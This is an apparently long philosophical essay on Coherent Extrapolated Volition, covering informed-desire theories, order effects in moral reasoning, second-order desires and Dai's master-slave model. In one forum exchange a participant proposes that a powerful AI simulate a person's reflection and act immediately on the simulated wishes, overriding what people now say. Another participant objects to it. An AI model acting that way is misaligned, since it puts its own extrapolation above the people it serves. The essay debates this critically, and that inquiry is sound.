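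The difference over facts can determine whether a desire passes. If a patient two centuries ago wanted a doctor to bleed him for a fever, as the best medicine of the time recommended, his desire could pass Brandt's test and fail Railton's. That counts against Brandt if we are asking what was good for the patient. But a person could at least attempt Brandt's therapy, while Railton's standard refers to facts that nobody may ever possess. A machine that extrapolated from everything it knew would fall between the two, and its answer would improve as it learned more science.

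Theories of this kind rely on what Loeb (1995) calls the epistemic intuition, which is that our motives are better when we are fully informed than when we are uninformed. The bleach and bleeding examples support this intuition about as well as any examples could, because in both the missing fact concerns whether an act will bring about what the person wants. Brandt counts many more facts as relevant, including any fact that would change a desire if the person dwelt on it, even if the desire involved no mistake. Such changes may not all be improvements.

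### Vivid facts

There is good reason to want more than bare information, because a smoker can recite the statistics on lung cancer and go on smoking untroubled. It seems natural to say that he has not really taken them in. Vividness is supposed to give facts the weight they ought to have.

Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways that move a person differently. In the trawler example, Fred can picture a crew of fifty coming home, forty-nine of them unhurt, or he can picture one man's hand in a winch. Both pictures are accurate, and both can be as vivid as you like. He might sign up after picturing the first and stay at home after picturing the second. Telling him to represent the facts vividly does not settle which picture he should use or, if he uses both, how long he should look at each. A defender could ask for the representation that gives every fact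 its proper weight. But the exercise was meant to find out how much weight the facts should have with Fred, so the defender would need to know the answer in advance.

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), gives cases in which vivid knowledge would remove a desire that had nothing wrong with it. Someone who enjoys eating in company would be too disgusted to continue if he were vividly aware of his companions' digestion, yet nobody thinks his wish to dine with friends rests on an error. An honest official who turns down bribes would give in if he dwelt vividly enough on what the money could buy.

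Railton's version handles the dinner fairly well. The informed self may be unable to face its own food but still see that the actual diner isn't thinking about intestines, and so want him to go on enjoying the company. Railton's version handles the official less well. If vivid thoughts of money have made his informed self want the bribe, that self may also want the actual official to take it. Someone who is only defining a person's own good could accept this and say that the bribe would be good for him although it is wrong. That reply isn't available for CEV, which is meant to capture what the official wants on the whole, and his honesty looks like a better guide to that than a craving the procedure itself produced. Requiring him to picture the harm done by corruption just as vividly would make the result depend on which pictures happened to grip his imagination harder.

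### Knowing what a life is like

Fred can read the trawler's accident record, but it is less clear whether reading could teach him how twenty years at sea would change him. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the full-information approach is unworkable, largely for reasons to do with experience. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, he relies on the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by a person who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, an old fisherman's years at sea would affect how he experienced life in a monastery.

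If both claims are true, Fred becomes fully informed by living one of his possible lives, having his memory of it erased, living the next, and so on. After the last life, he regains all the memories and compares the lives. Sobel thought this amnesia model was the most plausible way to reach what Rosati (1995) describes as a "bird's-eye perspective" over a person's possible lives. Sobel raised four objections, and Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether each also counts against the extrapolated volition of a single person.

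The "too many voices" objection, which does not depend on amnesia, is that one person's idealised selves may give conflicting advice. People's outlooks change, so there is an idealised Fred for today, another for next year and another for his old age. Picking one looks arbitrary. Combining them requires deciding how much of what the young Fred wants is worth giving up for what the old Fred wants, which is the familiar problem of comparing different people's welfare, but within one life. Assuming that they will all agree is a large claim made without evidence.

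Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a model inspired by Nick Bostrom's parliament. The machine simulates many versions of Fred, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a body whose members vote and trade. Yudkowsky, commenting on the post, called this the best model yet offered and said that the only limit on the number of voices was what the hardware could handle. Another reader asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as the final way to compare the welfare of different people. That seems a fair question. Thomas Cederborg's problem with the random dictator could also recur if one of Fred's possible selves came to hate the others.

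Two of Sobel's objections concern the amnesia. The first is that once Fred's memories return, he will remember each life from the outlook of someone who has lived thousands. Remembering a life this way may be quite unlike living it, so he may judge those lives poorly. The second is that the process might drive him mad. One could stipulate that he stays sane, but perhaps any version of Fred enough like him to speak for him would go mad, and then no sane version could be his adviser.

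The parliament avoids both difficulties, since each member lives a single life and nobody forgets anything. It has other problems, which the post acknowledges. If Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only from the inside, no member can compare its own life with all the rest. Many of the possible Freds may be insane, so insane members could decide the vote of a parliament chosen at random. Simulations detailed enough to be useful might also be people, to whom someone would have obligations.

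In the comments, Yudkowsky replies that he doubts the right judgement of a life is the one you would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a splendid idea, but he does not want his extrapolated volition to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather have it model how his present values judge possible experiences, including the experience of having new desires and satisfying them. This avoids the heroin problem, but it would also stop the fisherman's contentment from counting directly in favour of going to sea. That may seem a mistake, since his contentment looks like evidence of a kind that the addict's craving is not. Yudkowsky says he has moved the problem more than solved it, and he has no good idea how a process that feels nothing could have accurate values about conscious experience.

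The remaining objection is that an idealised self might judge the actual life not worth living. Death is sometimes better for a person, but Sobel worries that a self used to perfection would look at an ordinary life as we might look at our own after a severe brain injury, and condemn it for how far it falls short. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this objection "plausibly retains its initial force" against their parliament.

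Yudkowsky traces it to the way people score outcomes as gains and losses from their current position, with a loss hurting two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Invented figures show how the bias could work. Suppose a day in the idealised life is worth 100, a day of Fred's is worth 10 and a day of being dead is worth 0. An adviser who measures from its own position and doubles its losses gives Fred's day a score of −180. If it also gives death a score of 0, because nobody is there to suffer the drop, it will conclude that Fred is better off dead. If it scored outcomes instead, it would rate Fred's day at 10 and death at 0, and prefer that he live. Yudkowsky thinks any workable extrapolation would have to convert gains and losses into outcomes anyway, since scoring by position leads people into circular preferences. The adviser would then also need an accurate model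 of Fred, so that it knew how happy he would be to go from 10 to 30. This is a good answer to the bias, but it assumes that there is a right place to put the zero, and someone who has known only perfection may put it well above a day of Fred's.

Another reader suggested that the obvious advice would be to raise Fred to the idealised level instead of killing him, since the process has already shown that this is possible. That changes the recommendation but not the low opinion of his present life, and Fred might not want to be raised either.

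Another answer is to give the adviser only knowledge that the person could obtain in time. Such an adviser has not known a life that Fred could never reach, so it has less reason to look down on his. But "in time" is ambiguous. If it means before Fred has to choose, the limit excludes the facts that made the condition attractive, because a thirsty man with no laboratory can't find out what is in the glass. If it means eventually, given unlimited years and a superintelligent tutor, the limit excludes hardly anything. The limit would work better if it applied to experiences and not to facts, since a thousand years of bliss might make the adviser contemptuous of ordinary life, and knowing about the bleach would not.

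Muehlhauser and Williamson also defend CEV more generally. A philosopher who defines a person's good as what an ideal adviser would recommend needs the definition to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. They read CEV as only a technique for finding out what is good for people with reasonable accuracy, so it can tolerate some failures. This makes the objections about amnesia and the number of voices much less serious. But Muehlhauser and Williamson do not say what the good is that the technique is supposed to find. Someone who holds the later theory on Arbital also cannot use this defence, because that theory identifies what is right for a person to do with the result of the extrapolation. If that result included the idealised self's contempt for ordinary lives, they could not call it a measuring error without first showing that the extrapolation had gone wrong.

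### Which facts, in what form, and whether to know at all

"Knew more" therefore can't be applied until someone specifies what knowledge to add and how. Facts about an act's consequences can be added freely, including facts the person could never have discovered. If a fact shows that the thing a person wants doesn't exist as they conceived it, the person also needs some say over what replaces it. Experience has to be limited, because enough of it would turn the person making the judgment into someone else.

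The extrapolation also needs a rule for how the facts are presented, and that rule can't be to use whatever presentation changes people's desires the most. One cautious option is to run the extrapolation many times, each with a different accurate presentation, and rely only on wants that appear in nearly every run. Fred would refuse the bleach however someone described it to him. But if he would join the trawler after one true description and stay at home after another, his volition is spread, and the choice should remain with him.

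Some people would also prefer not to know. Yudkowsky's Fred, who won't hear that the diamond might be in box B, counts as muddled partly because he would be indignant at finding box A empty. But a person who declines a fact and would stand by the consequences is not muddled. Suppose a woman whose father had Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, refuses to be tested for it, as many people in her position do. An idealised self that only advises can know the result without her learning it. But if a machine with access to her results acts on that advice and starts nudging her towards early retirement, she will guess, so the idealised self may sometimes have to advise as if it did not know.

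A conductor who auditions violinists behind a screen wants to judge them without knowing who is playing. She knows that seeing the players would sway her, so a version of her who had seen them would be the judge she meant to keep out. The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" offers her some protection. On Yudkowsky's account, the procedure checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out his volition. He writes there of desires and aspects of personality, but the same check could cover facts. It would have to come before the facts are added, because once the conductor knows who is playing, the screen no longer protects her judgment.

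## Adding reasoning

Fred could know every relevant fact and still reason badly from them. Yudkowsky's condition "thought faster" addresses this. In his example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking smarter, by which he means "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes" that make them use more computing power or more neurons.

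Arbital also includes speed in its description of what people would want if they could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments. But its list of changes for a single person omits speed and instead includes the ability to consider more arguments and "assess their validity". Together, these descriptions cover more time to think, greater capacity for thinking, and better standards for judging one's thoughts. The differences matter because each change interferes with Fred to a different degree.

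### Time, capacity and standards

Extra time to think looks reliable in the banana example because the person wants the banana both before and after the week's thought, and anyone can check whether the three ropes bring it down. Moral questions can rarely be checked this way. Extra time also leaves a person's way of thinking unchanged, so it helps less when the fault lies there. An astrologer with thirty more years would probably produce a more elaborate astrology, and a man who has quarreled with someone can spend an extra week finding better excuses for himself.

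Extra mental capacity changes the thinker. Suppose Fred can hold four considerations in mind at once and the extrapolation raises this to forty. He could then compare whole plans instead of fragments of them. But a mind has many parts, and someone has to decide which ones to enlarge. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that "there is no canonical way to scale" a human being up.

Enlarging a body raises the same problem. A man twice Fred's height with the same proportions would weigh eight times as much, but his leg bones would have only four times the cross-section, so someone would have to redesign his legs. Someone enlarging Fred's mind could increase only his memory and inference, increase his imagination and sympathy as well, or increase everything in proportion, including his tendency to remember slights. Each change would make him more intelligent in some sense, but the more sympathetic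 Fred might well disagree with the others about how to treat a neighbour.

Yudkowsky's word "straightforward" rules out the strangest redesigns, but his measure of distance doesn't distinguish between two changes that would take Fred equally far from who he is now. Fred himself would probably prefer a better memory to longer grudges. But if we rely on that preference, we are no longer just making him think faster. We are also consulting his wishes about what kind of person to be.

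Improving a Fred's standards without taking sides is harder still, because somebody needs a view about which standards are better. Two Freds with the same facts, the same memory and the same year to think could disagree about whether disgust is ever evidence of wrongdoing, or how far to trust their elders. A machine can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but most moral disputes are about whether to accept a premise, or whether two cases are alike enough for the same verdict. The assessment of "validity" that Arbital calls for has to include judgements of that sort.

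Yudkowsky does not claim that a neutral standard exists. His *No Universally Compelling Arguments* argues that any argument, however convincing we find it, would fail to persuade some possible mind. He therefore takes the standard from the person, as in Arbital's account of rightness. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he shows how someone could use that standard against their own prejudice.

In Yudkowsky's example, someone finds marriage between people of different races disgusting and offers the disgust as a moral intuition. He replies that there is no general rule that we must obey intuitions, and that such a marriage hurts nobody if both parties consent. The person can weigh that argument using the rest of their morality and reject the disgust. The approach is attractive because it doesn't impose an outside norm on them. The drawback is that people with poor standards must start from those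 standards and can improve them only by steps the standards allow.

### Marcello's objection

All this assumes that Fred would reach one particular conclusion if he considered every argument. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts about metaethics, Marcello Herreshoff saw no particular reason to expect that. The order in which a person meets the arguments, or their mood when they do, could influence which ones they come to trust. Each argument they trust then affects how they receive the next, so a trivial difference at the start can grow into a large one. People who discuss CEV still call this Marcello's objection. Some make the stronger claim that one could convince people of practically anything by choosing the right order.

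An invented illustration shows how this could happen without any lies or missing information. On Fred's islands the eldest child inherits all the family's land, and Fred is considering whether families should divide it. There are three arguments:

- A, with a strength of +3: under the present custom, younger children go hungry.
- B, with a strength of −3: after a few divisions, the plots would be too small to feed anyone.
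- C, with a strength of +1: a nearby island divides its land and has fewer feuds.

Fred's lean starts at 0, and a positive lean favours division. He accepts an argument only if its strength exceeds his lean against it. If he accepts it, he adds its strength to his lean; otherwise his lean doesn't change.

| Order | Lean after each argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 3, 4 | In favour |
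| A, C, B | 3, 4, 4 | In favour |
| C, A, B | 1, 4, 4 | In favour |
| C, B, A | 1, −2, 1 | In favour, narrowly |
| B, A, C | −3, −3, −3 | Against |
| B, C, A | −3, −3, −3 | Against |

Four of the six Freds end in favour and two against, although all have heard the same arguments. More time would not make them agree. Each time the Fred who started with B returns to A, its strength of 3 only equals his lean of 3, so he rejects it again. More capacity might help, since a Fred who could hold all three arguments in mind at once would not have to consider them in sequence. He would still need a rule for combining them, which is a question of standards.

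Yudkowsky replied to Herreshoff that one should build an AI to act only where the extrapolation is coherent. He later said he had known about order effects when he wrote the 2004 essay. In the essay's terms, they are one source of spread. On this view, the machine should leave the inheritance case to Fred.

The rule would let the machine act if the younger children's hunger had a strength of 4 rather than 3. The six orders would then end at 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1, all in favour, so order would affect how strongly Fred leans but not which way. If people's reasons for not wanting to be poisoned or turned into paperclips outweigh any opposing reasons by a good margin, those wants should survive in every order. It is harder to say whether many other wants would.

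### Whether a reasoner would correct for the order

A defender of CEV suggested on LessWrong that the objection no longer applies once the person knows about order effects. These effects are facts about the person, so an extrapolation that adds knowledge would include them. Most people dislike having values that depend on which argument they happened to hear first, so they would keep reflecting until they reached a stable set. The defender called this a hypothesis.

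It is a reasonable one, but people can correct for the same bias in different ways. Suppose that two Freds each see the table above. One adds up all three strengths, gets 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and favours division. The other trusts only arguments that he would have accepted in every order. None of the three qualifies, because he rejects A and C whenever B comes first, and rejects B whenever A comes before it, so his lean stays at 0. Their conclusions no longer depend on the order of the arguments, but the two Freds still disagree. They could argue about which correction is better, but they might hear those arguments in different orders and disagree about that as well.

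Another difficulty is that knowing about a bias may not remove it. If anyone can resist order effects, one would expect professional philosophers to. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave hypothetical moral scenarios in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and to two comparison groups, academics from other fields and people outside academia.

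One familiar pair of scenarios involves a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, he can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order of the scenarios affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the other groups. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine that harm intended as a means is worse than harm merely foreseen. This second result matters more for extrapolation, because a principle adopted by accident would influence later judgements.

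In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman again compared philosophers with other academics, using trolley cases and a choice between responses to a disease, which they described in terms of either lives saved or deaths. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who already knew the problems, reported a stable opinion before the experiment, or claimed expertise on the issues involved.

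Later work has been slightly more favourable to the experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases of judgement. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though in some cases they did a little better than the laypeople. The study was broader than the earlier experiments and did not repeat them.

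These results count against the idea that ordinary expertise and a pause for thought will make someone's judgements stable. They are weaker evidence about an idealised Fred. An extrapolation could show Fred the answers of all his other versions, whereas a philosopher who has read about order effects still does not know what she would have answered if the cases had come in a different order. Fred would also have years to think. The experiments varied the order of examples, and the order of full arguments might have a different effect. But the reply to Marcello's objection depends on people being able to notice and remove such influences, and the people with the most practice at moral argument showed little sign of doing so unaided.

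### How much agreement would remain

If reflection does not remove the effects, Yudkowsky can fall back on his rule that the machine acts only where the answers agree. Critics respond that this may leave it very little to act on. One critic, who collected the objections to CEV in a 2024 LessWrong discussion, said the dispute was about whether any substantial region of agreement exists, not whether people are incoherent in a few unusual cases.

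Another participant told the critic to send him all the money in his bank account, since someone without coherent preferences presumably wouldn't mind. The critic objected that he obviously had preferences, including one to keep his money, but these belonged to his present, unreflective self, and no idealised version of him was guiding his actions. The other participant replied that the critic must also have views about which kinds of reflection improve his preferences. He said the core of CEV is applying those views to the preferences, so the result should be at least as coherent as the person is now.

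That last step does not follow. Suppose Fred now firmly favours the eldest child inheriting everything, but reflection would turn half of his possible selves against the custom, depending on what they heard first. Fred then has a definite want but no definite extrapolated volition. The critic's bank balance is a better case for CEV, because he would probably still want to keep enough to live on after reflecting in almost any order.

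One reader had already asked Yudkowsky what an AI should do if it reported that order effects had left a person's volition with no coherence at all. The reader argued that if the answer is not "nothing", and Yudkowsky has no other answer, his account of what "should" means is at least incomplete. Doing nothing can be defended as a tolerable policy, since Fred keeps his present mind and wants if the machine shuts down. But this does not help a theory on which the extrapolation determines what is right, because the theory would then give no answer where Fred had supposed there was one.

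Arbital treats a general failure to cohere as a sign that the designers have defined extrapolation badly and should revise it. This is partly right, since a procedure that found people had no stable wish to avoid being killed by a machine would deserve suspicion. But the same page warns against trying a dozen definitions in turn, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Designers who revise the procedure until its answers look sensible are also relying on their own judgment, which the procedure was supposed to improve on.

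For smaller failures, Arbital suggests falling back on what a less idealised version of the person would want. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the problem is explained, one could give them the topping they would pick if offered all three, or the one they would enjoy most, or let them choose and make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. This is sensible for pizza because all the toppings are acceptable. It is riskier for dividing land, where one person's choice may leave someone else hungry.

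Other defenders accept that there will be many answers but deny that this is a disaster. One defender imagined a thousand copies of a single thoughtful person, living comfortably for as long as they liked, with the machine carrying out any plan that a large majority of them supported. He agreed that small changes to this arrangement could lead to very different futures, and said he would be content with one of them picked at random. Many possible futures would be far better than the present, and accepting several of them as good does not require accepting a solar system full of paperclips.

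This has some appeal as advice about what to do with a machine, but it gives up part of what made extrapolation attractive for one person. The result would be what one of the people Fred could become would want, rather than *what Fred would want*, and Fred might reasonably ask why that person should speak for him rather than another.

A more cautious suggestion is to extrapolate less. Someone twice as intelligent as Fred, who thought for ten times as long with ten times the information, might reach much the same conclusions whatever route his reasoning took. Conflicting answers might appear only as these resources grew without limit. If so, "thought faster" gives a direction for extrapolation, and one should stop while the answers still agree. Nobody knows whether human values work this way. If they do, that is a reason to reject Arbital's "all the arguments", since considering every argument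 would produce disagreements that a more limited extrapolation avoids.

### Being persuaded and reasoning well

Getting the same answer every time would not be enough, either. An idealised Fred who always believed whatever flattered him most would be immune to order effects, but nobody would want his advice. Some dependence on order is also harmless, since a student has to learn arithmetic before algebra makes sense. It matters why an argument changes Fred's mind. He reasons well only if he responds to what the argument gets right, and a record of which arguments persuaded him doesn't show whether he did.

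People know this about themselves, which is one reason they sometimes refuse to listen. In *Fear of persuasion*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson describes the worry that whoever presents the arguments has selected them by criteria the listener does not share, so the listener hears a persuasive case without the counter-arguments. An extrapolation that considered all the arguments would remove that worry, but it would still have to present them in some order. Anyone who wanted Fred to favour dividing the land could begin with A, without hiding anything from him.

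Hanson asked, in a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, whether Yudkowsky meant arguments that would get us to act or arguments that would only get us to agree that an act is moral. Someone can accept the case for giving away most of their income and still not want to. Yudkowsky replied that the values we expect others to share are only a subset of our values and do not always outweigh the rest. An extrapolation of volition presumably has to follow what the person wants after weighing all of their values, so an argument they regard as correct might not change it.

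Another commenter there doubted that hearing more arguments improves people at all. He said that biases lead people in different directions as they hear more arguments, and that human brains did not develop to process an unlimited number of them. If a computer proved that he would devote his life to cleaning outhouses after hearing every argument, he would reject that version of himself, saying, "He's not in charge, I am." Someone who always answered this way could never learn from his better-informed self, but the answer is fair when the idealised self can't show that the arguments improved him rather than just changed him.

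A discussion on the same forum shows how quickly this becomes a dispute about standards. One participant said that if someone didn't consider conquering death a high priority, he would send them to LessWrong, teach them the techniques of rationality until they stopped repeating ideas they didn't really believe, and then ask again. A powerful AI could simulate this process without the wait, and start on conquering death straight away, as the simulated person would wish it had. Another participant found this frightening, and said she would much prefer the machine to ask why people did not want death conquered than to decide that it already knew.

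A further reply was that somebody else would send the person to church. The machine would then have to work out whether LessWrong or church makes people wiser, supposedly without any judgement of its own. Arbital offers a hopeful comparison. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept a machine that works it out from the evidence using probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses, though neither would accept one with the other's figure built in. But the scientists already agree on a method, and the person bound for LessWrong and the person bound for church may not.

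The first participant proposed sending people to both. He could not imagine that anyone who understood the methods of rationality and all the church's teachings would still recommend church, though he conceded that "maybe" was not good enough for an AI. A priest might be just as confident of the opposite result, and the order of the visits could matter. Another participant had once looked for ways to make the machine prefer "my/our/rational" way of extrapolating, but had since come to think that it should act only on what all self-consistent ways had in common. He expected this to be something like protecting humanity from extinction and otherwise leaving it alone, so Fred would still have to decide about the land himself.

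## Becoming the person one wishes to be, and growing up with others

More knowledge and more thought should help Fred avoid mistakes, which he already dislikes making. Yudkowsky's other two conditions, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", act on a person's wants directly. A man who hates his neighbour and wants him dead may hold no false beliefs, and a year of careful thought may not change how he feels. If the extrapolation removes his hatred, it isn't merely helping him get what he wanted.

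The condition that Fred become more the person he wishes to be needs a different defence, which is that Fred himself wants to be rid of the hatred. The condition that he grow up with others assumes that people are shaped by those around them, so a Fred who developed alone would be a poor guide to what Fred wants.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that every human being is "inconsistent under reflection", because we all have parts of ourselves that we would change if we could. In the simpler of his two cases, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man called Steve, but consciously holds that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on his behalf would not be helping Fred. (Yudkowsky would refuse to do it anyway, on his own ethics. He is asking only whether it would count as help.)

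In the second case Fred has decided to kill Steve and has a reason ready. He says that Steve hurts other people and that somebody needs to stop him. The machine can look inside Fred's mind, and the argument then runs like this:

1. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
2. He hopes to grow into a being who hates nobody. A forecast of his development shows this hope getting stronger, even after he gives up the mythology it came from.
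3. The history of his decision shows that he wants Steve dead because he hates him. The talk of protecting others is rationalisation.
4. A model of Fred with less hatred drops the wish to kill and is horrified at his earlier self.
5. Fred's volition therefore does not include his decision to kill Steve.

Steps 1 and 3 are almost enough to establish the conclusion. Fred has a rule against killing from hatred and is about to break it without noticing, so telling him gives him a fact he was missing, much like telling him where the diamond is. A milder example on Arbital is a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. He then sees a printout of his own emotions, finds a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and changes his mind.

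Steps 2 and 4 both involve Fred's wish to be a different person, and step 4 proves little without step 2. If the machine weakened Fred's conscience and left his hatred alone, the modelled Fred would want Steve dead and might despise the scruples that had held him back. Both he and the gentler Fred would regret what Fred had been before. The only reason to favour the gentler one is that Fred wants to lose his hatred and does not want to lose his conscience. If Fred knew that he hated Steve and had no rule about motives, the whole argument would depend on that wish.

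Step 3 also needs care, because a rationalisation can be true. If Steve does beat his children, a calmer Fred might still want someone to stop him, though probably not by killing him. Reducing Fred's hatred is a sensible way to find out how much of his stated reason he would still hold without it. In the essay he would hold none of it, but that is because Yudkowsky wrote the case that way.

Yudkowsky calls the result a medium-distance volition, one that Fred would accept only after long education and argument. Present-day Fred thinks he is protecting people. To agree, he would have to believe an unflattering account of his motives and then imagine not caring about something he now cares about intensely. He could follow the argument in time, so this is not a long-distance volition. Yudkowsky suspects that we would treat the same conclusion as short-distance if people routinely edited their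 own characters. Distance therefore depends on what a person is used to as well as on how far the extrapolation changes him.

Yudkowsky's rule lets human helpers act on a friend's volition only as far as the friend would readily agree, so a helper who hides Fred's knife cannot claim to be carrying out Fred's volition. Protecting Steve is reason enough to hide it.

### Human and humane

Yudkowsky uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for "that which, being human, we wish we were". He wants the extrapolation to include both. His list of what he values in humanity includes naughtiness and "juvenile mischief" as well as compassion and serene wisdom, so the person he has in mind is not a saint. He also says he has become more careful about giving up pieces of human nature.

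A person's wish about their own character affects nearly everything else they want, so it can increase or reduce spread, the unpredictability of an extrapolation. It increases spread when someone has not decided what kind of person to be, because that uncertainty affects hundreds or millions of other decisions. It reduces spread when, for example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. Following the wish also adds distance between the present person and the improved self, who may eventually become what Yudkowsky calls a Power, too alien for the present person to understand.

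"Humane" ordinarily means kind, but Yudkowsky defines it by what people wish to be, and kindness is not the only thing they wish for. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and blames his own weakness. Huck wishes he were a boy who would have handed Jim over, so by Yudkowsky's definition that boy would be more humane than Huck himself.

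If Huck knew more and had thought longer, he would very likely stop wishing to be that boy, so a defender would say that the conditions work together. But then the added knowledge and thought would have corrected him, and his wish to be better is safe to act on only after that correction.

### Whether a wish about wishes has special standing

The standard terms for wishes like Fred's come from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving for a drug, to understand his patients, without any wish to take it. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which is narrower than volition in Yudkowsky's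 sense.

Frankfurt compares two addicts. Both crave the drug, want to abstain, and end up taking it. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain, which makes that desire "more truly his own" and lets him say that a force other than himself drives him to the drug. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which desire wins. He may be clever and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants his craving to move him.

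Fred resembles the unwilling addict, except that he is struggling against hatred rather than a craving for a drug. If Frankfurt is right, an extrapolation that removes the hatred gives Fred the outcome he already wants from that struggle. This may be the best defence of the condition, but it doesn't cover a wanton, who has taken no side among his desires and has no wish to be a certain sort of person.

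Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why the side Fred takes should count for more than the side he rejects. Second-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict just increases "the number of contenders", and a person might care as little about which of his second-order desires wins as the wanton does about which of his cravings wins. A third-order desire in favour of the second-order one would raise the same question again. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He answered that a person can end it by identifying decisively with a first-order desire, so that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson found this arbitrary, because Frankfurt declares the regress over without explaining why the desire at that point is especially the person's own.

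Watson (1982) later raised a worry about where such desires come from, in the introduction to *Free Will*, an anthology that reprints both papers. He mentions the citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to want the lives it assigns them. Even so, they might have second-order volitions that work perfectly.

Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath does not value the child's death at all. Her values are the ends and principles that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as those of a good and defensible life. On this view, people first ask which action is worth doing, and their answer determines which desires they wish to be moved by. Fred's hope of hating nobody would matter because he judges that killing from hatred is wrong. Watson also describes desires that affect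 a person's judgement only while they last. Fred's conviction that somebody must stop Steve looks like an example of this.

This suggests reading "the people we wished we were" as a matter of judgement more than longing. That reading would rule out the wish of a man who daydreams about being ruthless but wouldn't defend ruthlessness if asked. It would still count Huck's wish, because he could state his principle calmly and thinks it correct. Watson does separate values from attitudes that rest on upbringing alone. For example, someone may still recoil from divorce out of habit long after he has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. But that test works only if the person has noticed the difference, and Watson concedes in a footnote to his later introduction that indoctrination is a problem for his own account too.

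Every ideal was shaped by something earlier, so a history of conditioning can't disqualify all of them. Watson points out that a person can disown some of his values only from the standpoint of his other values, and that if he disowned them all he would have no standpoint left. This seems the best argument for starting with Fred's present ideals, even though they may be wrong.

### Which part gets to edit the others

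Arbital lists greater self-control as one of the directions of extrapolation. It notes in brackets that this raises the question of "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts", but does not answer it.

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), by the computer engineer Wei Dai, describes a toy agent as a test for anyone who claims to know how to extract a person's preferences. The agent has an unconscious part, the master, which wants health, sex, status and power. Its conscious part, the slave, wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want. Only the slave controls what the agent does and says, but the master can reward it, punish it and change its values without its knowledge. For example, the master might make the slave love number theory because mathematicians have status. Some years later, the master might change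 the slave's values again, so that the slave suddenly sees abstract mathematics as a waste of time and thinks it should go into politics and philanthropy.

Dai considers three things one might extract:

- The preferences of the whole agent. The master's goals then look like the real ones, and the love of mathematics is a means to them, like the subgoal of a subroutine.
- The preferences of the slave alone. The slave is conscious and the master is not, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. But its values keep changing, so the result depends on the day of the extraction.
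- A compromise between the two. Dai attributes this view to Robin Hanson and says he does not really understand the rationale for it.

One commenter defended the second option by arguing that chance didn't matter, since people fall in love partly by accident and, on reflection, love no less for that. The same commenter argued that the master is really evolution and the slave is the brain, which people normally identify with. A master inside the mind that could switch off pain whenever this served its goals would have made torture painless. If the commenter is right, there may be no hidden agent in the mind whose wishes need extracting. But people still feel hatred and ambition, and the question of what may overrule those feelings remains open.

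For Dai's agent, the result also depends on the order in which the conditions apply, although Yudkowsky's sentence reads like a list of improvements that one could make in any order. The agent sincerely professes altruism while it is seeking power and often loses interest in altruism once power is secure. An extrapolation that strengthens the slave's present ideals will produce an altruist. One that first lets the agent grow up for fifty years, with the master still active and power within reach, may produce a tyrant who feels no guilt. Yudkowsky's rule that the procedure should first ask which desires a person wants included seems to favour the slave, at least at the time of asking.

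### Flongy

Yudkowsky's reply to the reader who wanted to start from the wisest people also rules out having the extrapolation make Fred wiser and then letting him sort out his parts for himself. You cannot ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier", where "flongy" is Yudkowsky's invented word, because you would need the flongier Fred's answer to know which possible Fred to ask. "Wiser" sounds better than "flongier" because we all have some idea of what it means, but a machine that has to get its definition from Fred has the same problem with either word.

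Some notation makes the trouble clearer. Let *s* be a standard of wisdom, Fred(*s*) the person Fred becomes when made wiser by that standard, and W(Fred(*s*)) the standard that this new Fred would choose. The circular question asks for a standard that satisfies

*s* = W(Fred(*s*)).

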